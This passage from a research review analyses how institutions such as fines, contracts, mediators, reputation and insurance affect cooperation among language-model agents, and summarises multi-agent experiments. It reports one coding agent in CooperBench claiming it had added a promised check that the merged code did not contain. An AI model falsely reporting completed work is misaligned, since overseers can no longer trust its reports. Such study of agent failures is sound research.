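Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. Adding a short protocol to the prompt (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready) doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83 percent. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half of the program's output. Hiding other agents' revenues, along with public messages and each agent's own earlier notes, had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, but only from 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 percent, which was within the margin of error.

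The bonus, an institution that changes the payoffs, worked where agents had nothing to gain by defecting, because it gave them a reason of their own to do what the prompt had already asked. However, the remedy that works best is a poor guide to the cause of a failure. GPT-5-mini appeared unwilling rather than incompetent, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus.

### Rules for sharing and checking information

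Information can go missing even when every agent is willing to share it. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Zhengye Han, 2026) tests this with a puzzle that has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards that each rule out some answers. No agent sees enough cards to solve it alone. In the version with rules, four agents each receive four different cards and write down the cards' contents. A program checks every record against the original card and adds the correct records to a shared table, which a final agent uses to choose an answer.

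With these rules, five calls to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat five calls to one with 70 billion by 58 percentage points, although both systems started with the same cards. A larger model can reason better about the clues it sees, but it cannot use clues it never receives. The small model's accuracy depended on how many clues reached the table. It was right 26 percent of the time when three agents saw two cards each, 96 percent when three agents saw four each, and 100 percent when four agents covered all 16.

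Agents need to check information as well as share it. In another puzzle, several agents repeated the same misleading clue, so a false answer seemed to have wide support. Comparing each report with its source put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one.

The gains disappeared when the rules no longer had a reliable signal. In one experiment, Han added one false record to the shared evidence. Checking the record against its source made the final answer 50 points more accurate than checking only its format. Han also simulated reporters that could profit by lying. Auditing 10 percent of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27 to 54 percent when audits could detect fabrications. When they could not, penalties made no difference at any of the four levels tried.

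Two things limit how far these results apply. The checking program could see the original cards, but real institutions often have no access to the truth. More capable models may also need less help. In three other tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules, apparently because it could work out the same information from the raw material. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a great deal in those tasks.

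Most of these tasks contain no conflict of interest, because every agent is trying to find the right answer. The exception is the audit simulation, where the agents that lied were simple programs rather than language models. When Han gave them the same opportunity to lie, Llama and Mistral models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

### Broken promises without temptation

The previous sections used the share of promises that agents keep to judge whether others can rely on them, but a low share does not by itself show that agents were tempted to defect. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents that each had to add one feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies, which a program then merged. The two features were compatible, and an agent gained nothing by spoiling its partner's work.

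Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. Agents would agree on where each should work but not discuss what their code should do.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 of the failures by hand. In 42 percent, an agent had been clearly told what its partner was doing but acted as if the partner were not doing it. In 32 percent, an agent broke a commitment, and in 26 percent the agents failed to exchange the necessary information. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. A penalty might have made that agent more careful, but it could not have removed a gain from defection, because the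 agent had none.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the failures of trust. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot verify, and an agent working on its own copy of the code cannot verify what its partner says about the other copy. The researchers suggest that agents make promises their partners can check, for example by pasting the relevant code into the message, but they did not test this.

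Trust may also fail to change what an agent does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often did not choose the action with the highest payoff given their own beliefs, partly because they favoured certain action labels. Experimenters should therefore record both what an agent expects its partner to do and what the agent then does, so that they can tell whether distrust caused a failure.

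### Commitments against a bank run

A bank run is a classic example of a failure caused by distrust. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated one with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. A depositor gets 1 for each unit it withdraws and 1.114 for each unit it leaves in the bank until the end, if the bank survives. The bank has to sell assets cheaply to pay for withdrawals, and it fails once depositors withdraw more than 8.48 of the 15 units.

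These payoffs resemble a Stag Hunt. We calculate from the bank's assets that a depositor that stays gets at most about 0.84 per unit if the bank fails. If we treat the decision as a single choice, staying is better when the bank's chance of survival is above about 0.6. This threshold is somewhat higher if a final rush of withdrawals leaves less to share.

Fu and colleagues built two similar situations. In debt rollover, eight lenders decide in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later. In crowdfunding, a project needs 14 of 15 possible pledges. Only unpledged money earns interest, so each backer would prefer the others to pledge first, which adds a small conflict of interest.

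Seven models played each game five times, first without any way to communicate and then with one of three kinds of commitment. Under paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offered agents money to commit to staying. Under unpaid agreements, the same party asked agents to commit without payment, and agents could leave after giving notice. In coalitions, the participants organised themselves and could see how much other members had committed. The simulation enforced every commitment while it lasted. The table gives the share of games that succeeded.

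| Situation | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Debt rollover | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Crowdfunding | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

The commitments worked without payment, and in two of the three games the unpaid versions did better. Promising payments added to a bank's debts, so banks made fewer offers and fewer depositors committed. Early commitment also seems to matter. Games in which more than 45 percent of participants had committed at some point in the first three rounds succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when at most 10 percent had. This comparison does not prove that early commitment caused the success, because agents that commit early may also be less inclined to leave.

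The averages hide large differences between models. With DeepSeek depositors, all five banks survived without any commitments, while GPT-5.6 Terra's banks failed every time, even with a coalition. Each combination was played only five times, so the results for individual models are rough.

The main weakness is that Fu and colleagues never tested talk alone. Promises might have saved many of the banks because, as in the four-player Stag Hunt where promises worked well, an agent that plans to defect has little reason to lie about it. The commitments both bound agents and gave them new information, so we cannot tell which restored their confidence.

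### When nobody has the job

Agents can share a goal, understand it and trust each other, and still fail because each leaves a task to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders. One assignment was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Another assignment was to write a program that recommends news articles, where attracting more readers meant recommending more misinformation.

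In both assignments, the teams paid less attention to safety than a single agent using the same model. All the agents shared the two aims that were in tension, and none stood to gain at another's expense. The table shows how much several changes improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five Claude models.

| Change | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Articles free of misinformation (percentage points) |
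|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. Naming one closed the gap in the sepsis task but had no significant effect on the news recommender unless the manager also wrote a safety specification. Group chat did not reliably help. Its average effect on the sepsis task was not statistically significant, and the effect ranged from a gain of 54 points with Claude Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 points with Claude Opus 4.6.

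Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, even though the prompt told them to fix problems anywhere in the code. This suggests that giving the job to one particular agent matters.

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. The researchers did not control the behaviours directly, so these results do not prove that the behaviours caused the difference.

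Catching more sepsis cases also raised costs, so a higher safety score does not necessarily mean higher welfare. Srinivasan and colleagues judged the teams against what a single fully informed agent would have chosen, assuming that such an agent strikes a reasonable balance between safety and cost.

### What an institution's success reveals

If an agent defects even though it understands the game, has the information it needs and knows that its partner will cooperate, its defection is good evidence of a conflict of interest. If each of the two trading agents is paired with a partner that always cooperates, we would expect it to switch to the new ordering system but still flood the database.

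Many institutions help without restraining anyone who wants to defect. A shared table can supply missing clues, a binding commitment can reassure nervous depositors, and a safety lead can do a job that everyone else has left. The claim that institutions matter most in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore too broad if it covers all institutions. It is more plausible for those that remove the gain from defecting, such as fines and enforceable contracts.

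We also cannot infer a conflict of interest from the fact that an institution helped. An experimenter can learn why it helped by removing one of its functions at a time. In the bank run, for example, a coalition could publish its members' commitments without locking their deposits. If the bank survived as often as it did with deposits locked, the depositors had needed only reassurance that the others would not withdraw.

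## Choosing an institution and setting its strength

If an agent would defect even when its partner was certain to cooperate, reassurance isn't enough. An institution has to change what the agent gets by defecting, and we can calculate by how much from the payoffs. In the two trading agents' shared database, R = 2, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so an agent gains 1 point by flooding the database whatever the other does.

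### Fines

A fine of F for every defection lowers T to 3 − F and P to 1 − F. Limiting queries is the best reply to a cooperator if 2 > 3 − F, and the best reply to a defector if 0 > 1 − F. Both conditions hold when F is above 1, so the 2-point fine in the first section was about twice as large as necessary. In general, a fine must exceed greed (T − R) to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and must also exceed fear (P − S) to make cooperating dominant.

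These minimums assume that the database's owner catches every defector and never fines anyone by mistake. If the owner catches only a quarter of defections, a defector loses F/4 on average, so F must be above 4. Mistaken fines also raise the minimum. If the owner catches half of all defections but wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, defectors lose only 0.4F more in fines than cooperators on average. F must then be above 2.5 rather than 2, and cooperators lose at least 0.25 points a round on average.

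In a public goods game, the fine for each point withheld must exceed the player's net loss from contributing it. If contributions are multiplied by 1.5, that loss is 0.5 points in a group of three and 0.95 points in a group of 30.

### Leaving part of the work to talk

In the database game, greed and fear are equal, so a fine either leaves defecting dominant or makes cooperating dominant. When greed is smaller than fear, a fine between those two values turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The table shows this for a game with R = 3, T = 3.5, P = 1 and S = 0, where greed is 0.5 and fear is 1.

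| Fine | T after the fine | P after the fine | Resulting game | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 | Stag Hunt | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.3 | Stag Hunt | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 | Stag Hunt | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 | −0.1 | Cooperating is dominant | Not needed |

With a fine of 0.7, an agent does best by cooperating if it is more than 60 percent sure that its partner will cooperate, and a promise from the partner can make it that sure. The fine makes the promise self-committing but still not self-signalling, so Aumann's objection applies, and the fine works only if agents keep enough of their promises.

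The fine F should be large enough that the belief threshold, here 2(1 − F), falls below the share of promises that agents keep. If they keep 80 percent, the fine must be above 0.6, and if they keep half, it must be above 0.75. The experimenter should measure this share with the fine in place, because the fine may change how often agents keep their promises.

A small fine can also leave agents worse off. If talk fails and both agents defect, the 0.7-point fine leaves each with 0.3 points instead of 1. Assuming agents either both cooperate or both defect, the fine raises their average payoff only if they cooperate more than about 26 percent of the time.

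When greed is larger than fear, a fine between the two turns the game into Chicken. With R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, for example, a fine of 1.5 lowers T to 3.5 and P to −0.5. An agent would still rather exploit a cooperator, so promises of mutual cooperation are no more credible than before. To make them credible, the fine must exceed 2, the full amount of greed.

### Contracts

Agents can also agree in advance that a lone defector will compensate its partner. In the database game, a payment of c lowers T to 3 − c and raises S to c. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − c, and better against a defector if c > 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperating dominant.

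It matters that the defector's payment goes to the victim. If a lone defector paid 1.5 points to the database's owner instead, T would fall to 1.5 but a lone cooperator would still get nothing, making the game a Stag Hunt with a belief threshold of 0.67. Paying the same 1.5 points to the cooperator removes its fear of being exploited as well as its partner's greed. If both agents defect, neither owes the other anything, so a failed contract leaves them no worse off than before, whereas a fine on every defection would take points from both.

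Both agents must accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that side payments do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's agreement. Requiring everyone to accept the same contract avoids this problem. The agents also need something they can transfer and both value. Monetary compensation works poorly if one side has lost something that money cannot replace.

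### Repetition

If the same agents expect to meet again, a defector can lose future cooperation instead of paying a fine. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Two agents that cooperate until the other defects each earn R/(1 − δ) in total. A constant defector that meets such an agent gets T in the first round and P in every later one, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

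R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the database, the minimum is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The minimum rises with the temptation to defect, T. With R = 3 and P = 1, it is about 0.05 at T = 3.1 and 0.5 at T = 5.

Meeting the minimum makes cooperation possible, but agents may still need a lot of trust. In the table, agents in the database game choose between cooperating conditionally and always defecting, as in Skyrms's example from the first section.

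| Chance of another round | Two conditional cooperators, each | Defector facing a conditional cooperator | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.11 |

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, therefore describes repetition as transforming the problem of cooperation rather than solving it.

Human experiments support setting δ, the chance of another round, well above the minimum. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game where, by the formula above, the minimum δ is one-third. The first time people played the repeated game, the estimate was 55 percent with δ at 0.5 and 62 percent with δ at about 0.9. By the fifteenth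 time, the estimates were 50 and 81 percent, so δ made much difference only after people had gained experience. Agents that keep no memory of earlier games may not acquire that experience.

Talk can lower the required chance of another round by making agents more confident that their partners will cooperate. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, assumes that players put the chance that a partner will cooperate conditionally at 50 percent when they can't talk and about 90 percent when they can. For the database, his formula gives a minimum δ of 0.67 without talk and 0.53 with it. In his laboratory experiments, the lone cooperator's payoff (S) affected cooperation whether or not people could communicate. The simple minimum of (T − R)/(T − P) leaves out S because it applies to an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate conditionally.

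Agents must also not know which round will be the last. If they do, defecting is the best action in that round, because there is no later cooperation to lose. An agent that expects defection in the last round then has no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Punishment doesn't have to last forever to deter defection. An agent that defects once gains 1 point immediately. At δ = 0.8, it then loses 0.8 points on average if one round of mutual defection follows, which is too little to deter it, but two rounds are enough because it loses 1.44.

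### Reputation

When agents change partners every round, a defector may never meet its victim again. A public record of past actions lets the defector's next partner respond in the victim's place. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes made a similar argument against the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break agreements when he benefits from doing so. He argued that others would accept such a person into their society only by mistake.

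If the database records every defection and all later partners refuse to cooperate with the defector, the calculation is the same as for repetition, and the minimum δ is 1/2. An incomplete record requires a higher δ. Suppose each defection has a probability v of being recorded permanently. An agent that defects once gains 1 point now and, if the defection is recorded, loses 1 point in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least 1/(1 + v), so the minimum is 0.67 if the database records half of all defections and 0.8 if it records a quarter.

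The record must also distinguish exploiting a cooperator from punishing a defector. Suppose agent A floods the database while its partner holds back. Agent B meets A next and floods the database too, to punish A. If the record shows only that B defected, B's later partners will punish B. At δ = 0.8, B loses 4 points on average if it loses its good record, but only 1 point this round if it lets A exploit it. B therefore does better by cooperating with A, and A, a known defector, goes unpunished.

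To avoid this, Tewolde and colleagues start every agent with a "good" label, which changes to "bad" only if the agent defects while all its partners are good. Agents cooperate when everyone in their group is good and defect otherwise, so B keeps its good label after punishing A. To apply the rule, B's next partner must know that A was bad at the time, which requires knowing whom A defected against and whether that agent was good. The record must therefore cover partners, their partners, and so on.

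When the record shows only each agent's own past games, the proven result is weaker. Agents still have no reason to defect first, provided they expect punishment, but punishing may not be in the punisher's interest. Under this rule, a bad label also never becomes good again. If agents sometimes defect by accident, the designer would need to add a way to restore the label, for example after several rounds of cooperation with good partners.

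### Mediation

A mediator can make each agent's cooperation conditional on the other's within a single round. Each trading agent may control its own queries or delegate them to the mediator. The mediator announces in advance that it will limit queries if both agents delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will flood the database on that agent's behalf.

| | Other limits | Other floods | Other delegates |
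|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Flood** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives an agent the same payoff as flooding if the other agent limits or floods, and 1 point more if the other also delegates. It is always better than limiting queries directly. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better.

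No one can exploit an agent that delegates, so the mediator's rule works however large T is, as long as mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. A fine, by contrast, must grow with the temptation to defect. Unless the mediator charges a fee, an agent can also delegate without trusting the other to do the same. If the mediator charges each agent that delegates 0.3 points, an agent should delegate only if it thinks the other is more than 30% likely to do so. If the mediator charges the fee only when both delegate, delegating is weakly dominant again, as long as the fee is below 1 point.

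A mediator for a larger group needs a rule for what to do when only some members delegate. Suppose three agents play a public goods game in which each has one point to keep or contribute, and contributions are doubled and split equally among all three. If all contribute, each ends with 2 points. If one refuses to delegate and keeps its point while the mediator contributes for the other two, the free-rider ends with 2.33 points and the others with 1.33 each. If the mediator instead stops contributing when anyone refuses, everyone ends with 1 point. An agent then does worse by refusing than by delegating, but a refusal leaves the two agents that delegated with 0.33 points less each than if the mediator had kept contributing.

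*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates the same problem with agents choosing restaurants. A punishing mediator sends all the agents that delegated to the restaurant chosen by the one that didn't, crowding it for everyone. The Pareto mediator instead improves some agents' results without making any agent that delegated worse off. This is better for the agents that delegated, but as the public goods example shows, a mediator that never hurts them may be unable to deter free-riders.

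A mediator can also learn its rule. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one alongside agents that learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. When the mediator was trained only to maximise the total payoff, some agents refused to delegate, so the training also had to make delegating worthwhile for each agent. The mediator had more power when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time, because they couldn't leave as soon as exploiting the others became profitable.

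### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain any outcome that gives every player more than one of the game's Nash equilibria does. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires the full record described above.

The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means each player's plan is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, even points the players never expect to reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

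In the proof, all players start with the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because no player can gain by deviating from that equilibrium alone. Under repetition, a player that deviates from the better outcome gains a limited amount once and then loses something in every later round, so a high enough δ makes deviating unprofitable. If anyone refuses to delegate, a mediator applies the threat at once by playing the original equilibrium for those who did. A contract attaches payments large enough to make each player's part of the better outcome dominant, and if anyone rejects it, the players return to the original equilibrium.

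The theorem also covers how agents choose a mediator or contract. In the experiments, each agent proposes one, all agents vote on the proposals, and the winning proposal takes effect. If agents expect everyone to use only the mediator that achieves the better outcome, each has a reason to propose that mediator and vote for it.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four institutions. An agent gains nothing by accepting a contract that it expects the other to reject, or by delegating when it expects the other to flood the database. The theorem shows that agents can cooperate without acting against their own interests, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Agents still need to expect each other to use the institution, and talk can help create that expectation.

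Institutions differ in how much trust they require from agents. An agent that tries to cooperate with a constant defector in a repeated game gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round. An agent that is the only one to delegate to the mediator in our table loses nothing. In the database game, the owner can impose a fine above 1 without the agents' consent. Cooperating is then best whatever the other agent does, so the bad equilibrium disappears. A contract with a payment above 1 has the same effect, but only after both agents have accepted it.

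### Assurance in a Stag Hunt

A Stag Hunt needs no penalties, because cooperating is already an agent's best choice if its partner cooperates. An institution can instead protect an agent that cooperates alone. In the ordering system, where R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0, insurance that pays an agent 1 point if it switches alone lowers the belief threshold from 0.75 to 0.67, and a payment of 2 lowers it to 0.5. A payment above 3 makes switching dominant, so both agents switch and the insurer never has to pay.

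*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's general version of this result. For any equilibrium in which players do not choose at random, a reliable third party can make each player's equilibrium action dominant by promising payments only for outcomes that will not occur if everyone plays the equilibrium.

The insurer must be able to pay, or its promise will persuade nobody. In the four-player Stag Hunt, where hunting hare is worth 3 points, full insurance would promise each unsuccessful stag hunter slightly more than 3. If one faulty agent always hunted hare while the other three hunted stag, the insurer would owe those three more than 9 points in total each round.

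Insurance does not solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of that game. If an insurer paid a lone cooperator 1.5 points in the database game, S would rise from 0 to 1.5 while T stayed at 3 and R at 2. The game would become Chicken, and each agent would want to flood the database while the other held back and collected the insurance.

Agents can also buy the insurance themselves. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) gives an example in which two networks each gain 10 points if both adopt a new internet technology. A lone adopter loses 1 point, and a network that doesn't adopt gets 0. Suppose an insurance policy costs 0.1 points and pays 1.2 to a lone adopter. An insured adopter then gets 9.9 if the other network adopts and 0.1 if it doesn't, so adopting with insurance is always better than not adopting. Once each network sees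 that the other has no reason to refuse, it can adopt without insurance and save the 0.1 points. In theory, the offer works even if nobody buys the insurance, but only if each network trusts the other's reasoning.

Avramopoulos's other proposal is a vote on adoption that binds the networks only if all of them vote in favour. If the vote passes, a network that fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. A network that plans to adopt only after a successful vote therefore never does worse by voting than by abstaining, although everyone abstaining is still an equilibrium. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use a similar rule, collecting pledges only if a project reaches its target.

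Requiring every vote makes the scheme fragile in large groups. If each of 50 agents independently has a 1 percent chance of failing to register its vote, the vote succeeds only about 61 percent of the time. A Stag Hunt can have a lower target if enough agents pledge to make cooperating worthwhile for the rest. A lower target is riskier in a public goods game, because agents that haven't pledged still gain by free-riding on those that have.

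Insurance and binding votes both need enforceable commitments and a third party that can verify who cooperated. Insurers must also be able to measure what a lone cooperator loses. If no one can enforce an agreement, a non-binding vote, which is a form of cheap talk, may still help by showing agents how many others plan to cooperate.

### Information, enforcement, cost and fairness

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that cooperation in large groups depends on who interacts with whom, what agents know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. These factors also limit which institutions a small group can choose. The table lists the requirements for the database game.

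| Institution | Minimum strength | What someone must observe | Power it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A chance of another round of 0.5 | Each partner's past actions | None beyond the agents' own responses |
| Reputation | The same, with a complete record | Actions, and whether each defection was justified | Linking each record to the right agent |
| Mediation | A rule to cooperate only if both delegate | Who has delegated | Acting on the agents' behalf |
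| Contract | A payment above 1 | Who defected | Collecting payment from agents that consented |
| Fine | A fine above 1 | Who defected | Collecting payment without consent |

A mediator needs little information because it acts for the agents that delegate to it, so they can't secretly defect. Contracts and fines leave agents in control of their actions but require proof of what they did. If that proof is unreliable, the designer should check whether a mediator could control the shared resource directly, for example by processing both agents' queries.

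Cost also limits the choice of institution. Mutual cooperation earns each trading agent only 1 point more per round than mutual defection, but rewards for cooperating would have to exceed 1 point per agent in every round. The rewards would therefore total more than the agents gain by cooperating. If a fine deters defection, no agent pays it, and its main cost is monitoring.

Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, nevertheless found that rewarding firms for keeping an agreement produced more coordination than punishing them for breaking it, at every budget tested. In their simulated population, two firms did best by adopting different technologies, and firms tended to copy more successful ones. An institution had a limited budget to encourage firms to join the agreement and keep it. Rewards may have done better partly because firms avoid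 joining an agreement that could expose them to punishment. But the model assumes that a point of punishment costs the institution as much as a point of reward, which favours rewards if threatening a fine actually costs little. In the version where the better technology was most profitable, shifting reward money from compliance to joining reduced coordination.

An institution that makes cooperation worthwhile for everyone may still divide the gains unfairly. Suppose one agent can give another 10 points by giving up 1 of its own. The theorem on the four institutions doesn't cover this outcome, because the helper would be worse off. A contract can solve the problem if the other agent gives some points back in return. Any transfer between 1 and 10 points leaves both better off, so the agents also have to agree on how to split the 9-point gain.

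*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) gives a rule for equalizing payoffs when two firms should choose different technologies. Without compensation, neither firm would want to commit to the less profitable one. Suppose the better technology brings 5 points, the other brings 1, and proposing an agreement costs 1. If the firm with the better technology proposes the agreement, it should pay the other firm (5 − 1 − 1)/2 = 1.5 points, which leaves both with 2.5. Ivanov and colleagues use a weaker standard of fairness for mediators that requires only that each agent that delegates expect at least as much as it would get alone. A mediator could meet that standard while giving an agent almost none of the gain from cooperation.

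The simplest option for the two trading agents is probably to show each the other's query count and let them renew their agreement every day. With a 0.9 chance of another day, an agent does best by cooperating if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to cooperate conditionally. If one firm is about to leave, that chance of another day falls, and the agents will need a stronger institution. The database owner already controls access and could offer to process both agents' queries under a common limit. If the agents might refuse, the owner could instead fine an agent for exceeding the limit, provided it can tell which one did.

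## Testing whether institutions help more as conflict grows

A fine of more than 1 point makes restraint the best choice for both trading agents in the database game. But the fine is useful only if the agents would flood the database without it, even after talking. So the claim that institutions matter most in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that adding an institution to talk raises cooperation more there than in the Stag Hunt. Statisticians call this difference between two gains an interaction.

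### Comparing the two gains

Suppose an experimenter lets pairs of agents talk before playing our game with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, then repeats the experiment with a fine for defecting. The table shows invented results for three values of T.

| Game | Pairs that cooperate with talk | Pairs that cooperate with talk and a fine | Gain (percentage points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
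| Stag Hunt, T = 2 | 95% | 99% | 4 | 80% |
| Stag Hunt, T = 2.9 | 50% | 90% | 40 | 80% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4 | 40% | 88% | 48 | 80% |

The fine removes 80 percent of the failures in every row, so it adds more points where more pairs fail without it. In the Stag Hunt at T = 2, 95 percent of pairs already cooperate, so no institution could add more than 5 points. The gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 44 points larger, but because of this limit the difference is not strong support for the claim. In the Stag Hunt at T = 2.9, where talk is less reliable, the same fine adds 40 points, almost as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

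Someone deciding whether to pay for a fine should still look at the gain in percentage points, because a group that already cooperates 95 percent of the time has little use for a fine. But to find out whether conflict makes the fine more effective, the experimenter should compare games in which talk works about equally well, such as those at T = 2.9 and T = 4. The gains in those two games differ by only 8 points. With 100 pairs in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 16 points, and halving it would take four times as many pairs.

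For agents that care only about their own points, we can predict the interaction from the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 makes cooperating dominant at both T = 2 and T = 4. If every agent then cooperates, the difference between the fine's gains in the two games depends only on how much agents cooperated with talk alone. In Lorè and colleagues' experiment, a perfect institution could have added 17 percentage points of cooperation to talk alone in the Stag Hunt and 28 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among Duffy and Feltovich's students, it could have added 16 and 60 points. The same institution could therefore produce a much larger interaction among people than among language models.

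The agents must also be able to talk in both versions. If they can talk only in the version with the institution, its measured effect will include anything that talk alone would have achieved.

### Institutions described in a prompt

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 language models in six games with no mechanism, with a message, and with four kinds of institution. Their benchmark contains 1,535 stories in which a model advises someone facing a high-stakes decision. They gave each side's story to a copy of the same model and counted a success when the two answers together produced the highest possible total payoff. The models' release dates range from May 2024 (GPT-4o) to December 2025 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash).

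Without any mechanism, the models succeeded in 61 percent of scenarios. The table shows the results for each game and how they changed when the researchers removed the story and showed the models only the payoffs. In the Coordination game, the two sides only have to choose the same option. In the No Conflict game, one option is best for both sides whatever the other does.

| Game | Scenarios | Success with a story | Change with payoffs only (percentage points) |
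|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | −47 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | −23 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | −11 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | +2 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | +18 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | −7 |

The changes cover 14 models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the second test. Part of the success in the Coordination game came from models choosing whichever option the prompt listed first. When the researchers shuffled the options in a version that also stated the payoffs, success fell by about 10 points.

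Pairing each model with itself also makes cooperation look easier than it would be in a mixed group. When Cobben and colleagues combined answers from different models, success fell by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 7 in the Stag Hunt. The drop was largest for the most cooperative models, because they were often paired with a model that defected.

The researchers then tested the mechanisms on six of the models by adding a few sentences to each prompt. No program enforced the mechanisms. The table summarises what each model read and whether that text gave a self-interested player a reason to cooperate.

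| Mechanism | What the prompt told each side | Reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt | Reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will cooperate | Yes, if the message is believable | No |
| Contract | A contract binds the other side to cooperate | Yes | No |
| Mediator | A respected mediator privately advises you to cooperate | Yes, if the other side is likely to get and follow the same advice | No |
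| Penalties | You will pay a penalty if you do not cooperate | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Side payments | The other side will pay you to cooperate | Yes | Yes, if the payment is large enough |

All five mechanisms raised the average success rate, by between 3 percentage points for contracts and 31 for the mediator. The mediator's lead is surprising because its advice changes no payoffs. With the mediator, the success rate averaged about 93 percent. If every scenario counted equally in that average, models cooperated in at least three-quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. They may simply have followed the mediator's advice because the prompt called it a respected expert. One version of the prompt also presented the recommended action as the ethical choice.

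The contracts did worst partly because each model read only about the other side's commitment. In the Stag Hunt, this removes any doubt about the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it assures a model that its partner will cooperate and can be exploited. In Chicken, both models read that the other driver would swerve, and many went straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. A contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have made those crashes impossible, so the result is not evidence that enforced contracts fail in Chicken. It is a good reason to tell agents about their own commitments as well as their partner's.

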